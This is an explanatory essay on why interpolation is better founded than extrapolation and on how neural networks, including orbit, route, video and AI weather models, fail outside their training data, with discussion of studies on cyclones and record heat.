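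Interpolation has an advantage over extrapolation once we assume something about the system. Suppose the temperature in a room changes by at most 1 °C a minute, and two readings ten minutes apart both show 20 °C. Between the readings, the temperature must have stayed between 15 and 25 °C. An hour after the last reading, it could be anywhere from −40 to 80 °C under the same assumption.

When "interpolation" means predicting new cases from the same source as the old ones, random sampling also helps justify it. If a rule makes no mistakes on 1,000 fresh random cases, its error rate on that source is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the true rule is. Wolpert objects that such guarantees include inputs the learner has already seen, and that they apply to all the data sets a fixed true rule might produce, while a learner has one data set and doesn't know the rule. If all rules were equally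 likely, even a perfect score on 1,000 cases would leave a 50% chance of error on each unseen input, and Wolpert denies that this changes when possible inputs vastly outnumber observations.

His mathematics is correct, but this conclusion again depends on treating all rules as equally likely, in which case any perfect score would be luck. The chance of a perfect score by luck is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so anyone who gives a real pattern even a tiny initial probability should prefer it as an explanation. Random sampling also eliminates most rivals of the "grue" kind. A rival that differs from the true rule on 1% of cases has only a 0.004% chance of agreeing with it on 1,000 random ones. But sampling can never eliminate a rival that differs only on cases the source does not produce, so extrapolation needs further support.

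Interpolation is therefore better founded than extrapolation as long as the source stays the same, but we can only predict that it will. The hot box received the same button combinations as before, so every prediction about it was an interpolation relative to the data in the notebook, but the red rule was still wrong whenever the operator pressed the buttons.

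## How trained neural networks fail outside their training range

The red rule and the blue rule fitted the watcher's notebook equally well, and the same problem occurs in neural networks on a much larger scale. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the network's outputs match the data. Usually a great many settings of the weights match the data equally well, but they can give different outputs wherever there are no data.

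D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-back data but behave differently in use. They introduce the problem with an epidemic. In the simplest model of one, each infected person at first infects β others a day, and the infected recover at a rate of γ a day. Early on, the number of infected people is proportional to

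e^((β − γ)t),

where t is the time in days, so early counts reveal only the difference between the two rates. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, infections grow by 22% a day, and they grow just as fast with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5. But in the first case 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and in the second less than 5%.

They also trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is consistent with this result, because low error in the old conditions limits error in the new ones only when the two are similar enough.

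### Straight lines and constant guesses

Training favors some of the settings that fit the data over others. Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, a unit's output is flat on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with a finite number of these units therefore produces a line with a finite number of bends, and the line is straight beyond the last bend.

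Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. Training bends the network's output to fit the curve in that range, but there are no examples outside it to make the output keep bending. Past x = 1, the output therefore continues in a nearly straight line, with roughly the slope that x² has at that point, which is 2. The network predicts about 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

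Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved under certain assumptions about training that the output of a network of this kind soon follows a straight line in every direction away from the data. They also found that if the designer adds x² as an input, the correct answer is a straight line in that input, so the network only has to find its scale and can extrapolate correctly.

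The outputs of other networks drift towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues reported this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), mostly for networks that process images. As they distorted the images more, the outputs often approached the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For squared errors, that guess is the average of the training answers, which is 1/3 for x² between −1 and 1. They attribute this to unfamiliar images activating the network's learned features only weakly, so that the constant terms the network adds dominate the output.

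The two findings are compatible. An input of 3 activates many of the same units as an input of 1, only more strongly, whereas a badly blurred photograph lacks the patterns that the units respond to. Either way, the network's behaviour far from the data depends on how the network is built, not on the system it models. Extrapolating in a straight line is right if the system is linear, and predicting a constant is reasonable if the input has become useless.

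### Routes through Manhattan

A network can also leave its training range when none of its input values are unusual. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks almost always produced valid routes. The researchers then imitated road closures by forcing detours. When detours replaced about one turn in 100, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its trips.

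A driver who always takes the shortest route never makes a wrong turn, so the training data contained no examples of recovering from one. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the network's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. A network trained on random wandering handled detours much better. The random routes were less sensible, but they covered far more combinations of position and next turn, as an operator does by pressing the lamp box's buttons separately.

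### The orbit test step by step

In the later study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues, the network forecast positions very accurately but predicted forces poorly. The researchers measured its inductive bias by giving it new tasks instead of new routes, with only a few examples of each task. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends on its *state*, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A network that had learned those laws should treat two moments with the same state alike, whatever the task.

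To test this, the researchers created 100 small tasks. The correct answer in each task was a different weighted sum of the quantities that make up the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on 100 labelled examples of each task, then gave all the copies the same new moments from other orbits. Because 100 examples are consistent with many reasonable answers for new moments, they compared each copy's answers for pairs of moments instead of grading them as right or wrong. Each copy should give nearly the same answer for two moments with nearly the same state, and usually different answers for two moments with very different states. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to a simple learner that received the true state as input.

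The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones, even though its original position forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

The force test was a more concrete version. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Of the five nonsensical formulas that a search program found, one for each random sample of solar systems, one made the force proportional to

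cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not depend on the distance at all. When the researchers replaced the network with a method that looked up the two most similar known states and used their forces, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The examples and the search program were therefore good enough.

A search program always returns some formula, and if the network's predictions contain large, irregular errors, the formula will depend on the sample. The result therefore doesn't show that the network had learned five laws of gravity. It is strong evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it was using any law.

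The network also failed within its training range. For the formula search, the researchers chose test moments whose states were close to those in the training examples, and only the task was new. A model's domain of applicability therefore has to include the tasks it works for as well as the conditions it works under.

The researchers also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and all three models date from 2025.

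Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn what its training task requires without learning the full state. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted legal next moves. When researchers trained them further to draw the board, one type of network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the incorrect board matched those on the real one. On new tasks, all five types of network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves.

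Learning to predict Othello moves had still taught the transformer a good deal about the board, though less than a complete model would contain. When the researchers then trained it to say which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that started from random weights.

### Kepler and Newton from the same data

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training it had no information that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. After the network had trained on 20 billion symbols, a linear formula applied to its internal codes for the symbols explained only about 86% of the variation in their true positions. In this internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.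 The force depends on distance, which a network can hardly work out from such a distorted map.

In a simpler test with an object swinging back and forth, the quality of the map depended on the number of symbols V and the amount of data D. The share of variation that the formula missed was roughly

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of symbols therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The motion itself was the same, so the extra data was needed only because of how the researchers wrote the positions down.

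Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary decimal coordinates instead. Each prediction served as an input for the next one, so small errors now grew until the simulated planet fell into its sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.

The last change concerned *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can use. If the steps are short, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

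next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

With a fixed sun, the acceleration depends only on the current position, so two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with different context lengths and tested which quantities a linear formula could extract from the networks' internal activity.

| Context length | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's measurements explained |
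|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 positions | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The network with the short context had a Newtonian representation, and the one with the long context had a Keplerian one, as if it fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued the curve. Both learned from the same simulated orbits, so the difference came from their inductive bias. More orbits of the same kind would not have favoured the Newtonian representation, because both representations predict them correctly.

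Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and chose the context length accordingly. Someone who judged the networks only by their predictions would have chosen the long context, which gave lower errors. The short context also suited a simplified problem in which every sun pulled equally hard. In the original simulation, the suns varied tenfold in mass, and a network limited to two positions could not have worked out a sun's mass from them.

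Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in truly unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this. There is good reason to expect it in some cases, such as when a passing star knocks a planet into a new orbit. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would then mix the old orbit with the new one, while a network that used only the last two positions would soon use only data from the new orbit. But being able to extract the force from a network with a linear formula does not prove that the network uses the force to predict. When the strength of the pull is always the same, two positions also determine the entire ellipse, so the networks differ more in how they arrange information than in how much they have.

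### Balls in generated videos

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested video-generating networks trained from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls that rolled steadily, collided or flew through the air. The networks were given the first few frames and generated the rest. For balls with sizes and speeds within the training range, larger networks and more clips made the motion more accurate. Outside that range, errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither larger networks nor more clips solved the problem.

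In one experiment, the networks trained only on slow and fast balls. When the first frames showed a ball at medium speed, the networks tended to make it slow or fast in the frames that followed, even though this was interpolation in the geometric sense. They seem to have copied the training clip most similar to the input, and colour affected that similarity more than shape did. If all the squares in training were one colour and all the balls another, a ball in the squares' colour could turn into a square.

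The results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. In more complicated scenes, training on ten times as many kinds of combinations reduced the share of physically implausible videos from about two thirds to about one tenth. These were small networks trained on artificial scenes, so the percentages do not apply to commercial video generators, which are trained on a much wider range of material. That range also makes commercial systems harder to test, because an outsider cannot easily tell which collisions were in the training data.

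### Storms missing from the data

Researchers can control what a weather model trains on and still test it on real events. AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather and often forecast better than programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of one such model, FourCastNet, to test whether it could learn from weak storms how strong ones develop.

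The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. The researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant all storms of Category 3 to 5. Because this removed a quarter of the samples, they also trained models on data missing a random quarter of the samples but no strong storms. They trained other models on data missing the strong storms of only one ocean basin. They trained five models on each data set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

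| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| nothing | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| a random quarter, with no strong storms | about the same |
| all strong tropical storms | pressure hardly fell below 980 |
| strong storms in the western Pacific | storms there often reached Category 5 |
| strong storms in the North Atlantic | clearly better there than with no strong storms at all |

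Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by about 140 kilometres an hour within a day. Models trained on data that included strong storms made 255 forecasts for each training set, and almost all of these forecasts had Lee reach Category 5, about a day late. All the forecasts from models trained without strong storms had Lee weaken at first and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for the full five days. When these models started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they weakened it towards the range in that data.

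The usual scores did not reveal this failure, because the models trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones as well as the other models did. Checking for unfamiliar pressures would not have revealed it either, because the training data included equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat released when water vapor condenses. Low pressure comes with different winds in the two kinds of storm, and the models could not apply what they had learned from storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones.

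The models transferred some of what they learned about strong storms between oceans. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, models trained without any strong storms from that region did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. They attribute the success to similar physics in the two basins.

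Even the successful models had not learned all of that physics. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the model had been trained on strong storms. Training on them improved the forecasts of intensity but did not make the winds and pressures noticeably more consistent with each other.

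The study covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but testing this would take a lot of computing. Training the study's 25 copies took about 700 processor-days, with each copy running for about a week on four processors, and newer models need far more computing.

### The argument about record heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared finished models on record-breaking weather. The study divided the land surface into a grid and took the 1979–2017 record high for each calendar month at each point. Temperatures in 2020 exceeded these highs in 162,751 cases, and there were also tens of thousands of cold and wind records. Most of the AI models tested, including GraphCast, forecast temperature over all weather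 better than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For the records, HRES was better at almost every forecast length.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model never predicts more than 40 °C, its forecast will be at least 1 °C too low when the temperature reaches 41 °C and at least 3 °C too low at 43 °C.

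Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison was unfair. GraphCast and the other AI models in it were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 40 °C. The average is 40 °C, so a model that predicted averages perfectly would never predict a record in this case, although one occurs half the time. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 42 °C.

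This explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. On days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast is 2 °C too low. A single simulation equally likely to give 38 °C or 42 °C is also 2 °C too low on average. To do better, HRES must have had more information about the record days or run warmer than the average forecast on them. Zhang and colleagues checked a version of the second possibility by looking only at cases in which both HRES and one AI model forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. But Wessel and colleagues found that HRES also had much smaller errors on record days than the average of an ensemble of physics-based simulations, so part of the gap appears even when no neural network is involved.

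Their own test compares forecasts of the same type. Two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, produce dozens of possible outcomes, as the European Centre's physics-based ensemble does. The researchers turned each set of outcomes into a probability of record heat and scored it by the squared difference from what happened, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. For land temperatures in 2022, three days ahead, the AI models' scores were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every outcome in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the forecast length, compared with between 9% and 21% for the AI models.

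Much of the ensemble's weakness was overconfidence, which weather services routinely correct using statistics from past forecasts. After a standard correction, the ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but its probabilities were still less accurate than theirs.

The result also depends on which weather record the forecasts are compared with. Two widely used reconstructions of 2022 weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat but share only 317,268. The AI models lost their advantage in some comparisons and fell behind in others when they were judged against the first reconstruction. They were ahead again, by 7% to 19%, when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

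Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they state that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A local record is also a lenient test of extrapolation, because a model trained on the whole globe has data from hotter places. London's record temperature in July 2022, for example, had already been exceeded elsewhere. The cyclone experiment was stricter because it removed strong storms across the entire tropics from the training data.

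Results for cyclones are similarly mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare paths with sudden turns. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones. The models in operational use beat the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence against a general weakness in severe weather, but most of those cyclones probably resembled storms in the training data.

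### Wider data or better extrapolation

More varied training data removes many of these failures, as defenders of large models reasonably point out. Few situations will be new to a network trained on enough storms, streets and collisions. But a model may improve on a difficult case because its training data now includes that case or something like it, which widens the model's domain. Or it may get better at cases unlike anything in its data, and only this is better extrapolation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep a condition out of the training data while they increase everything else.

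Most of the improvements described so far came from a wider range of training data. Adding strong storms to the training set made them predictable, and random trips through Manhattan taught a network to handle detours. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer example, WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a database of cyclones as well as general weather data. The paper reports that its intensity forecasts are better than those of a specialised high-resolution model. For people who need hurricane warnings, an improvement that comes from wider data is good enough as long as the next hurricane resembles earlier ones.

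Adding data and enlarging the model helped much less when researchers left a condition out of the training data. In the video experiments, more clips and larger networks did not solve the problem of unfamiliar speeds. In the tests on materials, training on a hundred times as much data about other materials made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse. Sun and colleagues did not vary the size of their model, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a larger one would have learned strong storms from weak ones.

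The transfer between oceans falls between the two categories. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, the extreme rain in Dubai in April 2024, which GraphCast predicted well although the city had no precedent for it. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of that event, uses "translocation" to mean learning from similar weather in other regions. Such an event is unlike anything in the local data but resembles events elsewhere in the global data. Whether the model can use those distant examples depends on how it represents them, just as magnesium compounds were easy to predict from other elements and oxygen compounds were not. More varied data can help even without an example from Dubai, as long as it includes a similar event.

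The newest language models can collect data after training. When GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it could try an action, see the result and revise its guess. A weather model forecasting next week's storm cannot cope with new conditions this way, because it cannot experiment on the storm.

No historical record contains the strongest storms that a warmer climate could produce. Sun and colleagues suggest generating such storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data. If this works, the AI model will be able to forecast these storms because they will be inside its training range. The physics-based models will have done the extrapolation, so the forecasts will be reliable only if the equations in those models still describe storms stronger than any on record.
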